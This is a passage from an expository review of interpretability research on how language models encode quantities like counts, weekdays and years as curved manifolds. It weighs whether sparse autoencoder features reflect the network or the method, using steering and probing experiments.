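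Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied a different task in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They asked it to write sentences with a set number of words and a given last word. Three attention heads in one layer track how much of the sentence is left. One is most active fairly early, another in the middle and the third just before the end, and their combined output grows smoothly as the end approaches.

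The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't give the length. If a prompt contains two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will be about as long. Dunefsky and colleagues took prompts whose strings had 30 to 50 characters and replaced the activation vectors at the end of the first two strings with vectors from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

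The geometry matched Haiku's. The heads' keys encode the target length on one curve, their queries encode the current position on another, and the two line up where position and length are equal. The alignment was clear for two heads and somewhat skewed for the third. The similarities also show ringing. In a large collection of ordinary text, the heads' outputs also signalled the approaching end of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic codes and cells in text tables. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Haiku study, so this study is less independent than T-Tech's replication, but it extends the finding to another company's model and to many more tasks.

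### Duality and the complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues interpret both the count and what the model does with it in two ways, through features or through curves. They can describe a boundary head by listing how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature, or by saying that the head twists the count curve relative to the width curve. They hold that the activities of the ten features completely describe the representation of the count, apart from reconstruction error.

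The evidence is a little too weak to support "dual" if the word means two notations for the same information. The curve reconstructed from the features has kinks that the measured curve lacks. The curve alone also doesn't determine how many features there should be or where their ranges should end, so those divisions could belong to the network or to the dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious in their general statement, where they expect learned geometric structures to allow both a single overall parametrisation and local, discrete approximations.

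They don't think the two descriptions are equally simple. Features break the model into many pieces with many interactions, a burden they call a "complexity tax". If the count and the width had ten features each, describing one boundary head would take a hundred interaction strengths. The strengths would depend mainly on the difference between count and width, but a list of them doesn't make this pattern explicit. The curve view does, by describing it as a twist and its offset. On this account, the feature description may well be true but is needlessly complicated.

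Gurnee and colleagues still relied on the features to learn which quantities the model represents and at which tokens. They had first tried to understand the task with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of position and line width. But dozens of features seemed to be vaguely about line breaks until the researchers plotted their activity on text with known counts.

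Finding the curve also took researchers a lot of time, and it depended on having a quantity they could measure for every token. Character count can be measured this way, so they could sort activation vectors by it. They had no such scale for the parts of the computation that deal with meaning, like working out that the next word is "aluminum", and relied on the features alone there.

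## Do the discrete detectors belong to the network or to the method that finds them?

The twelve units on the line are parts of their network. Haiku's ten count features belong to a dictionary that researchers trained separately, and Haiku runs without them. Some of Haiku's own parts, such as the attention heads that count characters, do divide up a range. But a description in terms of discrete dictionary features may reflect the researchers' tool more than the model.

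*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains when a network's own units are the natural things to describe. In some layers, a function acts on each unit's activity separately, for example by setting negative values to zero. This makes the units' axes special compared with other directions in the space, and they form a *privileged basis*. InceptionV1's curve detectors are units of this kind. No such function acts on the separate coordinates of the vectors that pass from layer to layer in a language model, so one could rotate the axes of that space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs. Rotating the axes also turned the three cosine-tuned units of set A into the quite different units of set B. Where the network's computation favours neither set, researchers need another reason to pick out particular directions.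 A sparse autoencoder picks the ones that let it rebuild each vector from few active features.

### Why sparsity cuts up a curve

Suppose the activation vectors lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin of a plane. Four features, pointing right, left, up and down, are enough to rebuild every point, even though feature activities can't be negative. The point at 30° is 0.87 times "right" plus 0.50 times "up". Many autoencoders are trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of the activities. That sum is 1.37 at this point and averages 1.27 around the circle.

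With eight evenly spaced features, the two nearest to a point can rebuild it with activities that add up to 1.05 on average. With 24 features, the average is 1.006. The four original features already rebuilt the circle perfectly, so the extra ones reduce the penalty without adding information about the angle. Each feature's range also shrinks, from 180° with four features to 90° with eight and 30° with 24, and the features look more like detectors for particular angles.

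### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues examined how autoencoders handle curves when many are present at once. In their model, an activation vector is the sum of a few points, each from a different manifold in a large collection. One vector might combine a point on a curve for temperature, a point on a loop for the days of the week and a point on a surface for colours. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. They use the model to define their terms and don't claim that real networks fit it exactly.

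An autoencoder *captures* a manifold if one small, fixed group of features rebuilds every point on it to within a small error. The group can have no more features than the flat space containing the manifold has dimensions, which is two for a circle and about six for Haiku's count curve. For the circle, the decoder's constant term can shift the origin so that two features are enough, with activities of 1 + cos(angle) and 1 + sin(angle). Both features are active almost everywhere on the circle, so they work as coordinates rather than marking out parts of it.

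Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised encoder will capture a manifold if the reconstruction error is low, some group of k features spans the manifold's k dimensions, and the cosine between any two features in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1). That limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions. Neighbouring features in a ring of 24 have a cosine of 0.97, so the guarantee doesn't cover a dictionary that tiles a curve finely.

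Tiling takes two forms. In *shattering*, one or very few features are on at each point, and one turns off as the next turns on, much like narrow units laid end to end. In *dilution*, several redundant features cover every stretch of the manifold, and the active set changes gradually across it. Haiku's count features, about two of which are on at a time, seem closer to shattering.

The 1986 code for a dot in a square fits the description of dilution, and its heavy overlap made it accurate. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless consider dilution the worst case for interpretability, because no single feature shows how the whole is organised.

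### A test with known manifolds

To see which regime autoencoders end up in, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial activation vectors from 48 manifolds they chose. These were six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, rolled-up sheets, helices, flat disks and line segments. They scaled the manifolds to the same average size and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each vector was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, with almost no noise.

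The researchers then trained autoencoders with 512 features on two million samples. They used the TopK design, which keeps only the k most active features for each sample and sets the rest to zero, and varied k from 3 to 25. To measure how well an autoencoder captured a given manifold, they took the few features whose directions best explained it and checked how well those features alone could reconstruct it.

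At the lowest k, manifolds were split into pieces and shared features with unrelated manifolds. Capture peaked at a k of about four. At high k, many redundant features were active for each point, which diluted capture. Even at the peak, capture can't have been complete, because the 48 manifolds occupy 2.6 dimensions each on average, and capturing all four manifolds in a typical sample would take ten or eleven active features.

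The manifolds and the dictionary size stayed the same throughout, and only k, which the researcher chooses, changed. So at least in this test, the choice of k partly determines whether a circle shows up as a pair of coordinates or as a ring of detectors.

### Five designs on a real model

Bhalla and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote prompts that differ mainly in one property, such as "Today it's 47 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different temperatures, and recorded the activation vector at the last token in layer 19. They did this for nine properties, including age, year, day of the week, colour and sentence length. When they moved the vector along the curve for temperature, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly, so the model uses the curve.

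The experiments used five autoencoder designs, which enforce sparsity in different ways, trained on 500 million tokens. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the analysis covered the dictionaries that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. On average across designs and manifolds, adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well past the number of dimensions it occupies. No compact group of features was enough to reconstruct the manifold, so the real dictionaries were in the dilution regime.

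Some of the discrete features reflected the model and others reflected the method. When the quantity was the calendar year, most of the autoencoders learned some features for the final digit, which activate every ten years, and others for the decade. Together these identify the year, much as groups of grid cells with different periods identify a position. Bhalla and colleagues describe the curve for years as a helix, so the repetition may be in the model's geometry too. It also matches how people write years, and dividing the curve at random would be unlikely to produce it under several autoencoder designs. For the days of the week, though, the shape of the region where each feature was active varied with the design. TopK autoencoders divided the space by angle, whereas those with the standard penalty separated the days with flat boundaries.

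### Finding the features that belong together

If one curve is spread over many features, researchers have to work out which features belong to it. Some had done this by grouping features that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues explain that this can fail because two features that capture a circle as coordinates may be at right angles, and features on opposite sides of a ring of detectors point in opposite directions. Such features share a pattern in when they activate.

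Bhalla and colleagues therefore recorded only whether each feature was on (+1) or off (−1), and fitted a model from physics, the Ising model, to these records. It makes the probability of a pattern s proportional to

exp(Σ J<sub>ij</sub> s<sub>i</sub> s<sub>j</sub> + Σ h<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>).

The number h<sub>i</sub> accounts for how often feature i is on overall. J<sub>ij</sub> measures the direct tie between features i and j after allowing for all the others. It is positive if the two tend to be on together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. A strong negative tie is also evidence that two features are related. Features for Monday and Thursday, for example, exclude each other because they divide up the same week. The size of a group and the signs of its ties distinguish the regimes. A small group with mostly positive ties indicates capture, a large group with mostly negative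 ties indicates shattering, and a large group with a mixture indicates dilution.

They compared five measures of relatedness on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising ties clearly separated the three groups, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is on given that another is. Similarity of direction and ordinary correlation did not. Nine features is a small test, but the method also worked on a full dictionary for Llama, where it recovered the groups for temperature, colours and political leaning. It also found a manifold that nobody had looked for, which orders scientific text by how much measurement error and imprecision it describes.

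This partly removes a limitation of the Haiku study, which could find a curve only for a quantity that the researchers already knew how to measure. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once make the evidence less clear.

### Do different cuts explain unstable dictionaries?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization. They matched the features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of its match. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were shared. For a much smaller model, 42 per cent were shared, and about 35 per cent of the features appeared in only one of nine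 runs. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so they weren't simply noise.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is to be expected if concepts lie on manifolds. A curve has many equally good tilings, and a subspace has many equally good sets of coordinates, so each run may find a different one. As evidence, they compared autoencoders of different designs. The features' directions and their activities on random text both matched poorly, but the activities matched well when the comparison covered only the points on one manifold.

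This explanation can't work for every manifold, though. Suppose two dictionaries each tile a flat circle with eight evenly spaced features, and one ring is turned by half a step relative to the other. Every feature still has a counterpart within 22.5°, where the cosine is 0.92, so the matching rule would count all eight directions as shared. Rings of four would still match, because the cosine never falls below 0.707. In three dimensions, a feature can go unmatched. If one run uses three directions at right angles and another has a feature pointing equally between them, that feature's cosine with each is only 0.58. Different cuts can therefore make dictionaries look unstable only where a manifold, or a group of manifolds, spreads over several dimensions.

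Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, and estimated how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace they spanned recurred across runs even though the individual features did not. When the researchers made artificial data whose true features lay in a low-dimensional subspace, the autoencoders recovered the subspace but not the features.

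Their other results make the instability seem less serious. Removing unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details, such as particular strings of letters. The features that matter most for reconstruction and prediction are the ones that recur. The important detectors could therefore belong to the network, but many could also be tiles that shift a little from run to run and still pass the 0.7 test.

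### How many detectors does a curve have?

A feature that recurs from run to run may still depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the decoder directions of other autoencoders and found that features of a large dictionary often decompose into combinations of features from a smaller one. They suggest choosing the size that suits the task, unless a different method turns out to find the basic units.

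The circle example shows how the number of detectors could grow without limit. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models training as a choice of how to allocate features. If every concept in the data is either present or absent, one feature each is enough, and a bigger dictionary finds rarer concepts. But a manifold can use many features, each of which lowers the loss a little. Suppose the concept of rank i occurs with a frequency proportional to i<sup>−(1+α)</sup>, and n features reduce the loss on a manifold to n<sup>−β</sup>. If β is smaller than α, the common manifolds take most of the new features, and the number of concepts that a dictionary of N features discovers grows only as N<sup>(1+β)/(1+α)</sup>. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many concepts. In a simulation with just one such manifold,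 a dictionary of 100 million features found 3 million concepts.

The paper also contains the best evidence against this picture. Its circles had points at a single distance from the origin. When the distance varied, as it does if a concept can be present more or less strongly, the loss stopped falling at about two features per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. This is probably because a feature activates past a fixed threshold, and longer vectors pass that threshold over a wider arc, so arcs that fit together at one distance don't fit at another.

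The evidence from real dictionaries is inconclusive. Fine tiling should produce many features that point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. Dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B contained few such features, and in one dictionary the nearest neighbours of the most extreme cases never activated. Dictionaries for InceptionV1 contained more, but these could be duplicates. The paper leaves open whether real autoencoders multiply features in this way. The tuning curves from Llama show that autoencoders tile curves, but not that they would go on tiling them ever more finely.

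### True without being unique

A dictionary's features can describe the model truthfully even if its cuts are partly arbitrary. A feature is on when a weighted sum of the model's activities passes a threshold. If one dictionary has a feature that is on for counts from 35 to 55, and another has one that is on for counts from 40 to 62, both are facts about the model. They are compatible, just as "in the forties" and "between 38 and 52" can both be true of the same number. Paulo and Belrose accordingly call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present its features as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features".

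On this reply, dictionary features accurately describe the network's activity but aren't parts of the network, unlike the detectors in the 1986 scheme. That scheme's tiling of the line wasn't unique either, but any given network had one set of fields, and when a unit failed, the errors depended on its field. When a researcher deletes a dictionary feature, they subtract a direction that the model may never have handled separately. If any detectors realise the count, they must be elsewhere, among the network's units and attention heads.

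The usefulness of a tiling depends on whether a reader can infer the whole curve from its pieces. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the Bhalla study for a wider audience, mentions two features at opposite ends of Llama's temperature curve. Their automatically written labels concern cold weather and extreme heat, so a reader could guess the scale between them. But in an example from Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a curve orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The 23 features that reconstruct it have labels such as words beginning with "Hor", human evolutionary history and the sides of triangles, and none of the labels mentions rhyme. Goodfire attributes this to shattering, though some labels are so odd that the labelling may also be at fault. It still considers autoencoders valuable for breaking down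 a model at scale.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that interpretability should use geometric objects instead of single directions as its basic units. Opinion in the field has moved some way towards this view. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and affects the model's behaviour, so both directions and manifolds can count. They call the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They consider it an open problem whether researchers should accept several valid interpretations of one behaviour or expect a single correct one. They also warn that a second network trained to imitate a model may contain features that the model lacks.

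Manifolds also depend on researchers' choices. If researchers pick prompts that differ only in temperature and then look for the directions in which the vectors vary most, they have already chosen the quantity the curve will describe. The curve for political leaning came partly from texts that GPT-5 wrote for the purpose. Bhalla and colleagues report steering experiments for five of their nine manifolds (temperature, age, years, colours and days). For the other four, including political leaning, they show that the model's vectors have an orderly shape, but not that the model uses it.

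## Can an experiment tell the two descriptions apart?

Researchers can steer a model along a curve to learn whether it uses the order of the values on the curve. This experiment can distinguish a continuous variable from a set of detectors only if the two descriptions predict different results.

A network could represent the days of the week with seven unrelated detectors, one for each day. It could also place the days along a straight axis, so that a single number rises from Monday to Sunday. A third possibility is that its activation vectors trace a curve, which we can describe either as one continuous variable or as a row of overlapping detectors. For several quantities, experiments have produced good evidence against the first two possibilities, but they have done much less to distinguish between the two descriptions of the curve.

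### A point between Tuesday and Wednesday

In a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the linear representation hypothesis had combined two separate claims. The first is that every feature is a single direction. The second, which Olah considered much deeper, is that features combine by addition and become more intense by scaling. The second claim allows a feature to have several dimensions, as long as a more intense version of it is a longer vector in the same direction. For example, if the days of the week lie on a circle, faint and strong versions of Tuesday lie along one ray from the origin, and those of Wednesday lie along another.

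Each ray has a fixed meaning and works like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, so the circle is something like an "infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features". Researchers looking for a property they chose in advance, such as Tuesday, will still find a direction for it, but no ray is privileged over the others.

Olah then asked what distinguishes one multidimensional feature from several one-dimensional features that tend to occur together, and suggested that continuity would be evidence. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, it is more natural to treat the days as a single feature. A manifold might still have a privileged basis, just as the twelve tent-shaped units form one for the curve they trace. Olah offered all this tentatively and doubted that the definitions would last.

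### Does the feature split into parts?

Engels, Michaud and colleagues proposed a statistical test for multidimensional features in 2024 and published it in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025). They call a feature *reducible* if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, the latitude and longitude of places might be independent, while detectors for different dog breeds might never be active together. If no choice of axes splits the feature this way, it is *irreducible* and counts as a genuine multidimensional feature.

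A circle is irreducible. Its horizontal and vertical coordinates aren't independent, because a point at the far right must be at medium height, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. They aren't mutually exclusive either, because both are nonzero at almost every point.

Real data rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two measures. The *separability index* is the minimum, over all rotations, of the information in bits that one coordinate gives about the other. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around some straight line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. They grouped the dictionary features of GPT-2 by similarity of direction, a method that Bhalla and colleagues later criticised, and scored 1,000 groups. The group for days of the week had a separability index of 0.95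 and a mixture index of 0.475 in the plane where the circle was clearest. On the two measures combined, the groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

The test's result for a coarse code depends on whether each detector has its own dimension. With narrow units laid end to end, only one unit is active at a time, so the code is reducible. The twelve overlapping tents are less clear. Engels and colleagues describe exclusive parts as ones that cannot be active at the same time, but units 3 and 4 are often active together. However, their formula requires only that one part be exactly zero for some share of the inputs. Unit 4 is zero along 110 of the line's 140 steps, which gives the code a mixture index of at least 0.79. The code is therefore reducible by the formula, although its units jointly encode one position.

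The test's result changes when there are more detectors than dimensions. For example, eight evenly spaced features can reconstruct a circle in a plane, but the activation vectors are still the points of a circle, so the feature is irreducible. The result is the same for the three cosine-tuned units of set A. Because the test depends only on where the activation vectors lie, it can distinguish a curve from unrelated detectors, but it can't determine whether we should regard the curve as tiled.

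### Do models use the circle?

Because the test is purely statistical, Engels and colleagues also intervened on models. They used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", for which Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, gave the right day in 31 of 49 cases. They moved the part of the activation vector in the circle's plane to another day's point and set the rest to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. When they tried points all over the plane, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. GPT-2 has circles too but answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

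The seven days formed separate clusters at the corners of a heptagon, which seven detectors could account for. Engels and colleagues therefore gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday", and projected the activation vectors onto the plane in which the seven days vary most. The early version of each day lay towards the previous day, and the late version towards the next.

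This is the kind of evidence Olah had in mind, and it counts against a description with seven all-or-none detectors, only one of which is on at a time. But graded detectors with overlapping fields would give the same result, just as units 4 and 5 are both partly active when the point on the line is between their centres. The experiment shows only where the intermediate points lie, and Engels and colleagues did not test whether Mistral uses them.

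### Steering along the curve or straight across

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared two ways of moving a model from one value to another. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" For each possible answer, they averaged the layer 28 activation vectors over all the questions with that answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model normally gives the possible answers, which are usually highest for the right answer, with a little probability on its neighbours.

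They then moved the activation vector from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, along the fitted curve or along the straight line between the two averages. Along the curve, the most probable day changed in order, for instance from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated words was higher than that of any single answer.

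To measure how unnatural a path was, they calculated how far the model's probabilities were from the curve of normal answers at each step and added up the distances:

| Task | Steering along the curve | Steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight path was about 2.8 times as unnatural on average. The comparison isn't quite even, because steering along the curve changed only the 64 dimensions in which the curve lies, whereas steering in a straight line replaced the whole activation vector. Some of the difference may therefore come from straight-line steering overwriting information about the question.

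A second experiment avoids this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a natural sequence of answers and used an optimiser to find activation vectors that would produce it. The search started from the straight line and changed only 32 dimensions. The paths it found bent towards the fitted curve. For weekdays, they matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

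The same pattern appeared in a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The car moved smoothly up the hill when the network's activations were steered along the curve, but it blurred halfway along the straight line between the activations for two positions. In another test, Llama read long sequences of words that followed random walks on a hidden 5 by 5 grid. Steering along one dimension of the fitted surface moved the predicted position horizontally across the grid, with little vertical change.

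These results are hard to reconcile with a single straight axis, because the curve and the straight line would be the same path on it. A coarse code predicts them. Suppose we move the activation vector of the twelve tents in a straight line from position 47 to position 107. Halfway there, units 3, 4 and 5 are at half their activities for 47, and units 9, 10 and 11 are at half their activities for 107. Units 6, 7 and 8, which cover the positions in between, stay at zero throughout. The pattern therefore looks like a weak signal for 47 and another for 107, with none for 77. If we follow the curve, each unit comes on in turn.

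Unrelated detectors would also produce teleportation, since there is no reason why moving from a Tuesday detector to a Friday detector would activate one for Wednesday. They could even produce orderly steering along the curve, because the curve passes exactly through each answer's average. Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order of the letters and ages themselves, but took the order of the weekdays and months from the angles of the averages around a loop in the activation space. Only the weekday and month tasks therefore show that the model's own geometry puts the values in order. There is some independent evidence for letters, since straight-line distances between the averages correlated at 0.71 with distances between the model's answers. For ages the correlation was only 0.36.

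### Families of probes

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) looked for order among the detectors themselves. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activation vectors traced a curve. Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of nine means, spaced 50 apart. The probes picked the right mean 87 per cent of the time at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last.

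The probes for neighbouring means pointed in similar directions, and the researchers could estimate the probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400. Probes for unrelated classes could also be accurate, but the researchers noted that probes for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons would not generally have this structure.

Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, provide the theory behind such families. A *feature field* assigns a value to every point in some space, such as a probability to every possible mean. A *linear field probe* gives each point z its own list of weights, Ψ(z), and reads the field at z as a weighted sum of the activities x:

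field value at z = x · Ψ(z).

Yocum and colleagues proved that the geometry of these weight vectors determines which functions over the space the network can represent linearly. The eleven count units were similarly limited, because their tuning curves were too broad to allow a detector for odd counts. The nine probes are samples from a continuous family, and Sarfati and colleagues chose the spacing between them.

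When Sarfati and colleagues steered the model in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predicted distribution was much too wide by the time its mean reached 500. Steering along the curve kept the width close to its original value. An equal mixture of normal distributions centred on 300 and 700 would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224, so the widening resembles teleportation. Sarfati and colleagues also found that a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only for nearby pairs, and took this as a sign of curvature. The steering result is better evidence of curvature, because a probe with a fixed threshold between 300 and 350 would fail on distant pairs even if the axis were straight.

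An independent reproduction, *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (2026), confirmed most of these findings, including the similar directions of neighbouring probes and the advantage of steering along the curve. But estimated probes matched trained ones much less well than Sarfati and colleagues had reported, even when the reproduction used their code. The evidence that the probes are ordered is therefore stronger than the evidence that probes between them can be estimated accurately.

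### What each result rules out

The table below groups the main results. Its last column covers both descriptions of a curve, as one continuous variable and as a row of overlapping detectors.

| Result | Unrelated detectors | One straight axis | A curve, under either description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's answer depends on the angle around a circle of days | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits |
| "Very late on Tuesday" lies towards Wednesday | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
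| Probes for neighbouring means point in similar directions | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Straight-line steering makes the answer jump | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| Straight-line steering widens the predicted distribution | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |

These conclusions apply only to the quantities the researchers tested. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias) describes a method for comparing rival hypotheses about a feature's shape. In tests on reasoning about time, some features formed circles, others lines and others clusters. A model may well have a straight axis for one quantity and nearly separate detectors for another.

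Neither the results in the table nor the six-dimensional intervention on Haiku's character count favours one description of the curve over the other. A dictionary that spreads a curve across many redundant features would also fit the steering results.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) shows why the choice between the two descriptions is hard to test. The usual probe looks for a quantity the researcher specifies, such as a year. Modell's method instead searches for the smooth functions of the year that a weighted sum of activities predicts best. For the release dates of songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B, the best function was close to the year itself, and several others rose and fell between 1950 and 2020. If the year were encoded along a single straight axis, a weighted sum could recover only the year.

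Together these functions describe the curve, but rotating them gives another set that describes it equally well. When Modell chose the rotation that made the functions as sparse as possible, the rotated functions roughly separated the decades. Similar functions of a place's location in the United States separated many of the states. We can therefore describe the same curve with smooth functions of time or with approximate detectors for decades.

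Modell then steered the model along the curve of years, using 1,400 works and every target year from 1950 to 2020. This had some success in changing the release year the model gave, so the curve affects the model's answers. But the result would be the same whichever rotation we used to describe the curve. Many sets of tuning curves share the same geometry, so an experiment that acts only on the curve can't distinguish them.

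To find out whether particular detectors belong to the model, researchers could look for seams, places where precision or behaviour changes at the edge of a field. Suppose the tents on the line were 15 wide with centres 10 apart, so that half the line lay in two fields and half in only one. With the same noise as before, the smallest typical error would be about 0.27 steps where two fields overlap and 0.38 steps elsewhere. With tents 30 wide, three units respond almost everywhere, so the error is 0.43 steps all along the line. The broad overlap that makes the code coarse therefore leaves no seams to reveal the individual detectors.

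Weekdays are a poor place to look for seams because the model must answer with one of seven names, which divides the circle whatever the underlying code. Ages or temperatures would be better. In Haiku, the curve rebuilt from ten features had kinks that the measured curve lacked, which suggests that the dictionary introduced those seams.

Another approach is to remove a component of the model. Haiku's three boundary heads respond to different distances from the end of the line, so removing one should mainly worsen predictions at the distances where its output varies most. The shape of the combined curve isn't enough to identify those distances, because it doesn't show how much each head contributes.
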